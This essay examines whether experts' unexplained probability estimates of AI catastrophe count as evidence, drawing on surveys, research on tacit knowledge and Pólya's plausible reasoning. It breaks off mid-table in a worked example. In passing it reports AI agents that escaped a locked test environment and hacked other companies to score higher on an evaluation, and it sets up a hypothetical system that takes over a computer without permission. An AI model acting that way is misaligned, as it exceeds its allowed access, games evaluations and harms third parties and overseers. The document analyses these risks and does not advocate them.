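# Expert intuition as evidence about the risks of advanced AI

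## The question, and what experts say about AI risk

People who work on artificial intelligence often state a probability that it will end in catastrophe for the human species, informally called p(doom). This number is a credence, a person's degree of belief in a claim. In May 2023, many of the field's best-known scientists signed a one-sentence statement that described the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gave no probability. Journalists and survey teams have collected thousands of such estimates, very few of which come with a derivation.

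Suppose someone asks a researcher how likely AI is to cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment, and she answers "about 20%". She can list things that worry or reassure her, but she can't show why they justify 20% rather than 8% or 45%. The question is whether her estimate is evidence about the risk itself or only about what she believes.

In July 2023, Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, put the risk from advanced AI at about 20%. He also gave some of the inputs: a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level abilities within a decade, and a better than even chance that AI or its users would then turn those abilities against humanity on a large scale. Those two multiply to more than 25%, so something else must have lowered the total. Breaking the estimate into parts made it easier to dispute, but the parts were still intuitive judgements, like the total.

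Some researchers treat such answers only as facts about the people who give them. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which a team at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers what worries them most about AI. The team said it valued the answers as a record of how these people perceive risk, not for their predictive power. That is a good use of them, since what researchers fear may well affect what they build. But anyone who cites a p(doom) in an argument about regulation is using it as evidence about the danger itself, and that use needs to be justified.

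### What the risk is, and why nobody can count it

The risk in question is that AI leads to human extinction, or to a loss of human power so severe and permanent that it is comparable to extinction. The AI would be more capable than people at the work that matters most. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, set the threshold at systems "better at STEM research than the best human scientists". Such a system could escape its makers' control, or people could use it to create a plague. The definition excludes mass unemployment, widespread fake video, and even a disaster that killed a million people.

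Nobody can estimate the chance that advanced AI will cause human extinction the way an insurer estimates the chance of a house fire, by counting houses and fires. There is only one human species, and if it had already died out, nobody would be left to record it. An analyst can look for substitutes, such as earlier dangerous technologies or species that died out when a more intelligent one arrived, but choosing among them is itself a judgement, and different choices give very different answers.

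Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, criticizes claims of this kind in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. She argues that a scientific claim has to be open to disproof, and that one that isn't comes to resemble a religious argument. Her objection applies most strongly to a probability given on its own. If humanity is still here in 2036, that will refute neither the person who said 10% nor the person who said 0.1%. Her objection applies less to the beliefs behind the number, because people can test some of those, such as beliefs about how AI agents behave without supervision, long before any catastrophe.

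### Who the experts are

The word "expert" covers people with different kinds of knowledge. Machine-learning researchers know how to build and train AI systems. AI safety researchers study how a capable system might come to pursue goals its makers did not intend, and how to prevent that. Forecasters know how to turn scattered information into probabilities. The best of them, called superforecasters, have a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, usually without special knowledge of the subject. Risk analysts know how to break a hazard down into events, likelihoods and losses. Nobody in these groups has had practice with an actual catastrophe caused by advanced AI.

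The gap between the first two groups is wide. Field surveyed 111 people, most of them academics in machine learning, and found that 63% had either never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only its name. This basic idea in AI safety holds that systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as their own survival. The abstract gives a figure for the same concept that is hard to reconcile with this one. Safety researchers knew somewhat less about the harder parts of ordinary machine learning. Respondents also rated, on a five-point scale, how much they agreed that people overstate the catastrophic risks. Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and industry staff 3.57.

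Field suggests that unfamiliarity with the arguments explains much of the lack of concern. That may be right, but people who already fear a catastrophe are also more likely to read about it, and a single round of answers can't separate the two explanations. The sample is also limited, since one in ten of the people Field wrote to replied, and the safety group had roughly ten people, most of them from one fellowship programme in Cambridge.

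Forecasters and risk analysts often prefer to work with events that can be counted. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer, see how the group answered, and answer again. Its 272 participants gave 18 out of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, meaning roughly a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses, within five years under business as usual. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* uses a lower threshold of 50 deaths or 100 billion dollars of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance and the median superforecaster 70%. These figures are not comparable to p(doom) estimates, which concern much worse outcomes. Superforecasters and subject experts have differed by roughly a factor of ten on extinction-level risk, as Kauk (2026) notes in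 *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*.

### What individuals say

Field cites individual estimates ranging from effectively zero (Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta) to 99% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy).

New estimates appeared in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic, warning that it and OpenAI were gambling with humanity's future. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, backed him and put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%, which he called "ridiculously high" in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. *Will AI kill us all—or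 just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists higher estimates of about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and a reported 70% from Marcus Williams of OpenAI.

The estimates of 10%, 50% and 70% differ partly because they are answers to different questions. Hubinger's covers ten years. Irving, in the statement cited, named no period. Williams's covers three years, but assumes no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. Someone who thought some slowdown very likely could consistently accept both Hubinger's figure and Williams's. These periods and conditions are also easily lost or changed in retelling. For example, the summary above the Los Angeles Times article changes "within the next decade" to "this decade", which cuts the period by more than half.

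The definition of doom matters just as much. In 2023 Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, estimated a roughly 50% chance that humanity will have irreversibly damaged its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but only about a 20% chance of an AI takeover. Either number could be quoted as his p(doom). In September 2026 he gave no number but spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, has given two figures at once, above 50% based on his own impression and 10 to 20% after allowing for what other people think.

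None of this comes from a representative sample of experts. Irving and Nanda spoke in a series of video interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, the makers of the series admit that they approached people through their own contacts and ended up with too many members of safety teams.

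### What surveys find

The surveys by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, come closer to a sample of expert opinion. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the October 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents who had published at leading AI venues. The general question on extinction was what probability respondents put on future AI advances causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of ...". Another version added "within the next 100 years", and a third replaced the AI advances with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, each respondent saw a randomly chosen version, and the median answer to every version was 5% or 10%.

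The 1,321 answers to the general question had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because some answers were much higher than the rest. By Kauk's count, the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%, so at least one researcher in twenty gave 70% or more. Saying only that "AI researchers say 5%" reports the median accurately but describes the group poorly because it leaves out this spread.

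AI Impacts put its questions to researchers again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, the median on the general question had risen to 10% and the mean to 18.3%. The median had doubled, but the mean had risen by only about two points. People answer such questions in round numbers, and across all versions combined, 51% of respondents gave 10% or more. The middle respondent was therefore only just among those who said 10%, and if a few people in a hundred had answered 5% instead, the median would have dropped back. Concern probably rose somewhat, though much less than the median did.

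The sample also has gaps. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, about a tenth of the recipients replied, and 1,580 people remained after it removed those it had invited by mistake. The sample probably includes too few staff from the leading AI companies, because these companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts found its names. The answers were also more than eighteen months old when they were published.

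Critics also object to the question. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argues that framing a question around extinction promotes the idea. When the University College London team asked an open-ended question, only 3% of researchers named existential risk as their main worry. Portfolio is right that both results can be true, since the samples differ and a person can take a remote danger seriously while being occupied with more immediate problems. Still, someone who thought she had a 10% chance of dying in an operation would hardly rank that risk below her other concerns, so some respondents may not hold their estimates firmly.

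Who is asked makes a larger difference than any of this. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey that put an adapted form of the general question to the audience of an event at Harvard. Even before the event, the median answer was in the 40% to 60% band. People who choose to spend an evening on the subject are not typical, and the question's wording and answer format had changed slightly.

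### How much a stated number should move a listener

A listener who hears "about 20%" starts with some credence of her own. That is her prior: the credence she held before taking the new evidence into account. How far the evidence should move her depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. Bayes's rule joins the two, and it is simplest in odds (a probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9):

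$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

Here $H$ is the claim and $E$ the evidence. In words, the new odds are the old odds times the likelihood ratio.

Suppose a shop sells old violins with a famous maker's label, and one label in ten is genuine. A dealer examines one of the violins and says it is genuine, but cannot explain how he knows. If he says this of 80% of the genuine violins he handles and 20% of the fakes, the likelihood ratio is 80/20, or 4. His verdict, even without reasons, raises the odds that the violin is genuine from 1:9 to 4:9, or from a probability of 10% to about 31%. The violin is still more likely to be a fake. If he also called 80% of the fakes genuine, the ratio would be 1 and his opinion would be worthless as evidence, however confident he sounded.

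With AI risk, nobody has the dealer's two percentages. We can't count how often researchers say "20%" in dangerous worlds and in safe ones, so a listener has to judge the likelihood ratio as well. In some cases it is clearly close to 1. Kauk asked 241 language models the general survey question and got a median of 10%, with much closer agreement than among human researchers. But the models had probably been trained on published polls of experts, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. They would plausibly have given much the same figure whether or not AI was dangerous, as long as people had written the same things about it.

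An unexplained judgement is one whose grounds the expert cannot, or will not, set out in full. It is evidence of danger only if researchers would speak differently were the danger absent, which means that the likelihood ratio differs from 1. The further the ratio is from 1, the stronger the evidence, and a ratio of 1.2 changes almost nothing. Some listeners also have better grounds than others for relying on a judgement. A customer who has followed a violin dealer's verdicts for years may have grounds for putting the ratio at 4, while a stranger who hears the same verdict does not. The dealer cannot use his own verdict as the customer does, because it already includes whatever he noticed in the violin and he would be counting that evidence twice.

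## Judgements that experts cannot or will not explain

Experts leave their grounds unstated for at least three reasons, and a listener should respond differently to each. The violin dealer doesn't know his own grounds, so pressing him for them is pointless, and a customer does better to check whether his past verdicts were right. A mathematician who can't explain a proof to a dinner guest has an argument, but following it takes years of training, so the guest can ask another mathematician to check it. A police officer who heard of a planned robbery from an informant could state her grounds in one sentence, but that might get the informant killed. It helps if a judge can look at the evidence in private.

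An AI researcher's p(doom) may draw on a feel for how training goes wrong, a technical argument, and something she saw at work and isn't free to discuss.

### Intuition as recognition

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person can use but cannot put into words. The term comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who observed that people know more than they can tell. For example, most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but couldn't describe it well enough for a stranger to do the same.

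Research on chess players suggested how such knowledge works. As Kahneman and Klein (2009) recount in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, the psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that grandmasters could generally spot the most promising moves quickly, while mediocre players often never considered the best ones. William Chase and Herbert Simon then estimated that a chess master can immediately recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, which strong players take about a decade of serious play to learn. A familiar pattern brings a good move to mind, so the master needn't calculate every continuation. Simon later defined intuition as the recognition of patterns stored in memory.

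If that is right, it explains why a judgement can arrive without reasons, and why asking for the reasons gets so little, since a full answer would have to include much of the expert's collection of learned patterns. But recognition explains only where an intuition comes from, not whether it is accurate. People can also learn patterns that predict nothing, and those feel just as familiar.

Klein and two colleagues found a similar process in commanders of firefighting crews, who have no time to list their options. The commanders usually thought of only one option, drawn from more than a decade of experience, rather than comparing two as the researchers had expected. They imagined carrying it out, and changed or replaced it only if they saw that it would fail. A commander could explain this part of his decision because he had imagined it step by step, but he would find it much harder to explain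 why that option came to mind first.

Something similar may happen when an AI safety researcher hears a plan for controlling a very capable system and immediately feels that it won't work. The plan may resemble others she has seen fail, although those failed on paper or in weaker systems.

### The neonatal nurses

Tacit knowledge can sometimes be made explicit. Kahneman and Klein summarise a 1993 study by Crandall and Getchell-Reiter of nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit. The nurses could tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive. When the researchers asked how, the nurses at first couldn't say.

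The researchers then used cognitive task analysis, a family of semi-structured interviews. They asked about specific incidents rather than settling for a general account of how to recognise an infection. The interviews revealed a range of cues and patterns, some of which had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so a nurse relying on her knowledge of adults could have mistaken a warning sign for a reassuring one.

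Crandall and another colleague, Gamblian, confirmed the findings with nurses from a different hospital and built a teaching programme for new staff that spread widely. *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills* (Militello, 1995) used the same kind of interview for necrotizing enterocolitis, a life-threatening disease of low-birth-weight infants. It also found knowledge that was missing from the nursing textbooks of the time.

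These studies are good evidence that a judgement can carry information before anyone is able to explain it. A doctor who ignored the nurses until they could give reasons would have lost time that the infants needed. It is less clear how much information the nurses' judgements carried, because Kahneman and Klein's summary does not include how often they raised the alarm over healthy infants, and nobody can calculate a likelihood ratio without that figure. The researchers who studied the nurses could also use blood tests to check whether a nurse had been right. An interviewer could draw out the cues behind an AI researcher's 20% estimate of risk in much the same way, but no test result would then show which of those cues to teach.

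### When people give the wrong reasons

People often wrongly explain their own judgements. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed evidence that people have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. Sometimes their subjects didn't know about the thing that had influenced them, or about their own response to it. Sometimes they knew about both but didn't realise that one had affected the other. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people in this position explain themselves by working out what would plausibly make someone respond that way, rather than by real introspection.

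Suppose a researcher becomes worried about AI mainly because the colleagues she most respects are worried. If asked why, she may sincerely cite an argument about instrumental convergence, since arguments are what should persuade a scientist. A listener who then checks the argument is checking something that had little to do with her belief.

Psychologists disagree about how far to trust people's reports of their own thinking. As quoted in *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend*, Nisbett and Wilson thought there was enough evidence against introspective reports to ignore any argument that relied on them. Ericsson and Simon (the Simon who defined intuition as recognition) argued in 1984 that such reports are a rich source of data when combined with other data. The nurse interviews suggest a workable middle position. Kahneman and Klein don't expect experts to explain their decisions accurately,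 but think researchers can infer the cues from what experts say. Researchers then checked the cues from the nurse interviews at a second hospital.

### Kulveit's case against demanding reasons

The alignment researcher Jan Kulveit (2022), in *Limits to Legibility*, argues that asking experts for transparent reasoning can do real damage. He starts with AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. AlphaGo has roughly two parts, a tree search that works through possible continuations and a neural network that rates how promising each position is. Anyone who knows the rules can follow the sequences of positions in the search. The ratings depend on a huge number of earlier games, and it is extremely hard to trace any one rating to particular games. Someone who wanted to know why AlphaGo preferred a move could therefore inspect the sequences but not the reasons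 for the ratings, which matter most.

Kulveit thinks human experts also combine these two kinds of thinking, and that mastery often consists of the kind nobody can inspect. He adds that the mind seems to reach conclusions in one process and justify them in another, much as Nisbett and Wilson's findings would suggest. An expert may reach a conclusion by intuition and afterwards find a respectable argument that played almost no part in it. An opponent who refutes the argument will then be puzzled that the expert hasn't changed their mind. Similarly, a programmer could have AlphaGo search for a few continuations that happen to agree with its network's rating of a move. These continuations might convince an onlooker, but they would give only a superficial idea of why the program preferred the move.

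He expects a strong norm of giving checkable reasons to make this worse, because people will produce more arguments to cover their intuitions. He also expects them to think less well, just as a Go grandmaster who played only the moves he could best justify would become a much weaker player. Some people will give up a good judgement because someone refuted the poor argument they had attached to it.

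Kulveit gives the example of a conversation about whether to teach somebody Getting Things Done, a system for organising work. One speaker feels that it won't help. When his friend asks why, he cites two Twitter threads about research on similar techniques. He backs down after the friend objects that the studies are weak. Kulveit would rather he had admitted that he couldn't explain the feeling. He could have added that it probably came from meeting about a hundred people on courses, and that similar feelings had been predictive in more than half of cases. Kulveit's general advice is that an expert may rely on an intuition she can't explain, but should describe the experience that trained it.

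This is good advice, although the answer in the example is weaker than it sounds. If such systems fail for six people in ten, someone who predicted failure every time would be right six times in ten without knowing anything about the people involved. The listener needs to know how often the speaker has the same feeling about people who then do well.

Kulveit applies this to the long disagreement between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and one of the earliest people to warn that AI could kill everyone. Both have thought about AI safety for more than a decade. Kulveit thinks their real difference is often "taste", which affects how much weight each gives an argument and how good or bad each finds a possible future. He compares a newcomer to a Go beginner watching two grandmasters disagree about a position. The beginner can't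 have them settle it by playing the position out, because in a sense they are on the same side. Kulveit warns her against changing her mind because of a few hand-picked lines of play.

He may well be right that taste explains much of the disagreement, but that doesn't mean the taste is any good. The comparison with Go is weakest here, because AlphaGo's network learned from finished games, each with a winner. Neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky has seen how the development of advanced AI turns out, and where they contradict each other, at least one of them is wrong.

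### The case for reasons that others can check

Kulveit was replying to Elizabeth Van Nostrand's *Epistemic Legibility* (2022). Van Nostrand, who checks the claims in nonfiction books, calls a work epistemically legible if it is easy to check, whether or not it is right. She thinks the psychologist Carol Dweck's book *Mindset* is very wrong, but credits Dweck with describing her experiments so precisely that critics could point to what they disputed. If an author gives no reasons, a critic has to imagine and answer every reason the author might have, and may still miss the real one.

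Van Nostrand illustrates the harm that unexplained claims can do with the early advice on covid-19 from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the World Health Organization. Both maintained that the virus couldn't be airborne because its particles were larger than 5 microns, and neither gave a justification. Someone eventually spent dozens to hundreds of hours tracing the number and concluded that it probably came from studies of tuberculosis, which has to get deeper into the lungs than most pathogens do. She argues that people could have found the mistake much more easily if the agencies had pointed to their sources. The agencies had plenty of experts and the knowledge wasn't tacit, but few people could see how poor the grounds for the claim were because nobody stated them.

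*Reasoning Transparency*, Luke Muehlhauser's guide for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, allows writers to rely on intuition if they say so. It asks them to indicate how confident they are in their main claims and what kind of support they have, which can include a vague impression from reading or conversation, or a general intuition about how the world works. In his own report on which animals are conscious, Muehlhauser first produced probabilities by intuition, then reflected on what seemed to be influencing them, and only then filled in a table of factors. Because he explained this, his readers know that he didn't derive the probabilities from the table. Readers of Bengio's breakdown of his 20% can't tell whether the parts or the total came first.

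Open Philanthropy's staff doubted that it was clearly possible to build an advanced AI agent that avoided certain safety problems. Muehlhauser quotes them as saying that they couldn't easily summarise their reasoning, which came from reading and many informal conversations.

The two sides therefore agree in part. Van Nostrand also accepts "gut feeling" as a reason if the author labels it, and Kulveit thinks society as a whole would benefit from somewhat more transparency. They still disagree about how much an unexplained judgement can justify. Kulveit would let people act on intuitions that have outperformed explicit reasoning. Van Nostrand holds that an author who shields an idea from sharp criticism limits the calls to action she can base on it. Open Philanthropy took a similar view of its own work in *How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing*. It considered near-complete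 explanation appropriate for GiveWell, which exists mainly to make recommendations to the public, but not for itself.

That seems a sensible place to draw the line for AI risk too. A researcher can change her own career on a hunch, but she needs more than a hunch to justify asking a government to stop other people's work.

### Grounds that take years to follow

Sometimes the expert can explain their reasons, but only to someone who already knows the field. Van Nostrand asks only that readers without the background realise they haven't understood. It is worse if they wrongly think they have, which happens most easily with technical terms that are also ordinary words. AI safety has many of these. A researcher who says that a system "wants" something may mean only that it reliably acts to bring that thing about. A listener who takes this as a claim about feelings will reject a different argument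 from the one the researcher made.

Even specialists can differ widely in background, as Field found when he asked machine-learning academics about instrumental convergence. An outsider can study the background herself, or find someone who has it and doesn't already share the expert's conclusion. If that person follows the argument and can say which step fails, the outsider learns something about the argument that she couldn't learn from two experts who each report a hunch.

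### What laboratory staff have seen

Employees of AI companies work with models before the public does. Confidentiality agreements, commercial secrecy or fear of helping an attacker may stop them from describing what they saw.

On 28 July 2026, a group of employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 1,200 people had signed by the next day. They included Anthropic's chief executive, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Hubinger, Nanda, Williams and Coxon, whose warnings were mentioned earlier. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reprints the text. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to pace automated AI development deliberately, but did not ask for a slowdown now. They warned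 of "a real risk" that progress would accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and gave no probability.

A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Any employee who knew about this before the announcement had good reason to be alarmed but may not have been free to share that reason. The signatories may also know other things that have not been made public.

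Their comments support that suspicion less than one might expect. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list from the first day, has 1,134 signatories and 70 public comments. No commenter admits outright to withholding evidence, and many repeat familiar arguments about competition between companies. A few report things that outsiders can't easily see. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the training of the base models behind Anthropic's Claude, wrote that the models do more of the work every month, including designing and analysing experiments. An anonymous Anthropic employee wrote that people inside the companies are debating whether AI will advance itself beyond human control in two years or in four. An auditor could check Joseph's claim against the company's records. The anonymous comment reports what other people believe, and nobody can question its author.

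The signatures are weak evidence about the size of the risk, because people with very different estimates of it could sign the same text. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic signed although he doesn't think the pace of development is dangerous yet, while his colleague Elizabeth Edwards-Appell called what the industry is doing "insane and suicidal". Nate Soares of MIRI complained that the phrase "address emerging risks" could refer to current security failures or to machines replacing humanity. Mowshowitz thinks the ambiguity was deliberate, and justified by the number of people it allowed to sign.

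Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter, so their staff probably risked little by signing and might have signed even if the unreleased models were unremarkable. Still, 267 people signed anonymously on the first day, which suggests that some saw a risk in signing. Mowshowitz quotes a count from that evening showing that about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% at Google and its DeepMind laboratory. The fact that most staff hadn't signed isn't much evidence of safety either, because many may not have seen the letter yet and others may have shared the worry but disliked the proposal.

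An employee could state grounds like these, so a listener can ask for someone bound to secrecy, such as an outside evaluator or a regulator, to examine them. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI went further in his comment and asked for more openness about how companies train models and use them internally. Even without these measures, an employee can often say what kind of thing alarmed her, such as a test result or an incident, without giving the details. If incidents disclosed over the next year would have justified her alarm, people have more reason to take her next warning seriously. A claim to have secret evidence that nobody may ever inspect deserves very little weight, because someone with no evidence could make it just as easily.

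## Plausible reasoning: drawing conclusions without proof

Even if an AI researcher set out all her grounds, they would only make the danger of AI more or less credible, not prove it. Mathematicians are often in the same position. They usually decide that a conjecture is probably true long before anyone proves it, because otherwise they would have little reason to work on the proof. The philosopher David Corfield points out in *Bayesianism in Mathematics* that Andrew Wiles would hardly have spent seven years on Fermat's Last Theorem without great faith that it was true.

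The Hungarian mathematician George Pólya wrote *Mathematics and Plausible Reasoning* (1954) about plausible reasoning, which is inference that makes a conclusion more or less credible without proving it. Pólya thought mathematics was the ideal place to study it, because particular facts fit general laws more clearly there than anywhere else. He took many of his examples from his own research. He wanted students to learn to guess as well as to prove.

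### Pólya's patterns

In Pólya's most basic pattern, A implies B, and B turns out to be true. This doesn't prove A, but it makes A more credible. For example, Leonhard Euler conjectured that in solids such as the cube, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is always 2. If so, this must hold for the icosahedron, which has 12 corners, 30 edges and 20 faces, and 12 − 30 + 20 is indeed 2. Other solids might still break the rule, but anyone who was unsure of it now has more reason to believe it.

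A successful test of a conjecture counts for less if it closely resembles earlier ones. The Riemann hypothesis concerns the places where a function closely connected with the prime numbers equals zero. When Corfield was writing, computers had checked the first 1.5 billion of these places, and all fitted the hypothesis. He thought another 100 million of the same kind would hardly change anyone's mind, though 100 million from much further out would add a little support.

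A success counts for much more if it was improbable. The mathematician John McKay noticed that 196,884, a number from nineteenth-century work on elliptic curves, was one more than 196,883, a number from the apparently unrelated study of a huge algebraic structure called the monster group. People told him he was talking nonsense. But the next number in the elliptic curve series was 21,493,760, which is 21,296,876 + 196,883 + 1, and the two larger numbers in that sum also come from the monster group. Corfield judges that three or four such sums made a connection nearly certain, and Richard Borcherds later found one. These few sums were stronger evidence than billions of checks had been for the Riemann hypothesis, because without a connection they would have been an extraordinary coincidence.

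Another of Pólya's patterns is analogy. If A resembles B, and B is true, A becomes more credible. Euler used this to find the sum of 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 and so on, which was a famous problem. A polynomial can be split into factors, one for each value of $x$ at which it equals zero. The function $\sin x / x$ is not a polynomial, but it resembles one in several ways, so Euler guessed that it would split up in the same way:

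$$\frac{\sin x}{x} = \left(1 - \frac{x^2}{\pi^2}\right)\left(1 - \frac{x^2}{4\pi^2}\right)\left(1 - \frac{x^2}{9\pi^2}\right)\cdots$$

Euler also knew that the function equals $1 - x^2/6 + x^4/120 - \cdots$. The $x^2$ terms must match, so the sum he wanted is $\pi^2/6$. He checked this to several decimal places and still wasn't completely sure, but he was right. The same guess fails for $\tan x / x$, which is less like a polynomial. Analogies about AI, such as the comparison with species that died out when a more intelligent one arrived, are much looser than Euler's. Pólya thought that vague analogies contribute only to the general atmosphere around a conjecture.

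Finally, a claim becomes more credible when a competing claim is ruled out. In the 1840s, Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory of gravitation predicted. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier went through the proposed explanations and found that only the pull of an unknown planet further out could account for the discrepancy. Each explanation he rejected made that planet's existence more credible, although nobody had seen it.

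### Why surprise matters

These patterns follow from the rules of probability. The probability of A given B is the probability that both are true, divided by the probability of B. If A entails B, then both are true whenever A is, so

$$P(A \mid B) = \frac{P(A \text{ and } B)}{P(B)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

Unless B was already certain, $P(B)$ is less than 1, so dividing by it raises the credence in A. Suppose someone gives A a probability of 0.1. If she gave B a probability of 0.9, learning that B is true raises her probability for A only to about 0.11. If she gave B only 0.2, learning it raises her probability for A to 0.5.

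Ruling out a rival hypothesis works in the same way. If A and its rival R can't both be true, A entails that R is false, so ruling out R raises the probability of A to $P(A)/(1 - P(R))$. But it also raises the probability of every other remaining alternative. For example, if AI progress doesn't stall, both catastrophe and a good outcome from advanced AI become more credible.

Two experts who both see that A entails B must agree that B supports A, but they may disagree about how much. Pólya said that the direction of the change in confidence is impersonal, while its strength may be personal. For the icosahedron, for example, he reckoned that three numbers picked at random between 1 and 30 would satisfy Euler's formula about once in 60 times, so a success should count for a lot. Corfield replies that any such solid has at least one and a half times as many edges as faces. This rules out many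 of the combinations Pólya counted, so a mathematician who knew it would have been less impressed by the result.

Background knowledge of this kind is easy to state, but Pólya suspected that similarly trained mathematicians also differ on "still more obscure, scarcely formulated, inarticulate grounds". Tacit knowledge would be among these grounds. We can reasonably expect an AI researcher to explain why a finding should make people more worried, but she may find it much harder to explain why it raised her estimate from 10% to 20% rather than to 12%. Others can still criticize the size of the change, because it depends on how strongly she expected the finding, and she can write that expectation down before the test.

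### Pólya, Jaynes and the planet Neptune

Pólya would say whether evidence should raise or lower confidence in a conjecture, but he refused to say by how much, partly because of what happened when he tried to put numbers on Le Verrier's success. Le Verrier calculated where an unknown planet had to be and wrote to an astronomer at a well-equipped observatory. The letter arrived on 23 September 1846, and that evening the astronomer found the planet, now called Neptune, within one degree of the predicted position.

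A point picked at random on a circle has a 1 in 180 chance of lying that close to a given spot, so Pólya used 1/180 as the prior probability of the discovery. (For a point anywhere in the sky, the figure is about 1 in 13,100.) But $P(A)/P(B)$ can't be more than 1, so astronomers would have had to give Newton's theory a probability no higher than 1/180 before the discovery, which is absurd because the theory was already well confirmed. Pólya took this as a reason to avoid numbers.

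The physicist E. T. Jaynes found the mistake, as Corfield recounts. An astronomer who trusted Newton's theory would have thought the discovery highly probable, because he already expected to find the planet where the theory put it. The figure of 1/180 applies to someone who believes only that there is another planet somewhere along the circle. Pólya had really calculated a likelihood ratio, which multiplies the odds of Newton's theory against that vaguer hypothesis by 180. If an astronomer had put the odds at 9 to 1 in favour of Newton, they would have risen to 1,620 to 1, which is not absurd. Jaynes reported that Pólya accepted the correction and took a lively part in his lectures at Stanford.

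Jaynes had learned a great deal from Pólya and wanted to turn Pólya's patterns of plausible reasoning into exact rules. In *Probability Theory*, Jaynes (1995) argues that if people represent plausibility by numbers, Pólya's conditions and the theorems of the physicist R. T. Cox leave the ordinary rules of probability as the only consistent way to reason with those numbers. These rules determine how credences must fit together, but someone still has to supply the starting numbers, and Jaynes had his own ideas about how to do that.

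Jaynes's correction does not refute Pólya's other reasons for caution. For example, different kinds of evidence are hard to compare, and treating possibilities as equally likely just because nobody can tell them apart has well-known problems. Jaynes himself saw little hope of using Bayes's theorem to compare real scientific theories numerically, because the scientist's situation is too complicated. Pólya was wrong about Neptune, but his caution seems right for AI risk, where the possibilities are much less clear than the positions of a planet.

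### Reasoners who miss what follows from their beliefs

The derivation above also assumes that people know what their beliefs imply. Many accounts of ideal reasoning go further and require equal confidence in any two statements that are logically equivalent. Corfield argues that this requirement makes no sense for mathematics. A reasoner who met it would have been as sure of Fermat's Last Theorem before Wiles proved it as of the axioms it follows from. Similarly, before anyone had calculated the trillionth decimal digit of π, it was sensible to give each possible digit a probability of 1/10, although the answer already followed from formulas that mathematicians accepted.

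People can therefore have good reason to change their credences without observing anything new. Someone who is 60% sure that 91 is prime should change her mind when a friend points out that it is 7 times 13. Similarly, a machine-learning researcher who first reads about instrumental convergence may become more worried about AI without any new experiment. If the argument is sound, she isn't being gullible, but her earlier estimate, however sincere, left out something she could have worked out from what she knew.

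### A test for resource-seeking

Consider the claim that training AI systems to succeed at tasks tends to produce systems that seek resources they were not given, such as money, computing power or access to other machines. Suppose testers give a system a difficult task, and it takes over a second computer without permission. The claim is only about a tendency, so it doesn't entail this result, and the calculation needs Bayes's rule rather than the simpler formula.

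Ana and Ben both start with a credence of 30% in the claim, and both think a system with the tendency would very probably take the second computer. They disagree about what a system without the tendency would do. Ana thinks almost any capable system would have taken the second computer because the testers made it such an obvious solution, while Ben thinks only an unusual system would have.

| | Ana | Ben |
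|---|---|---|
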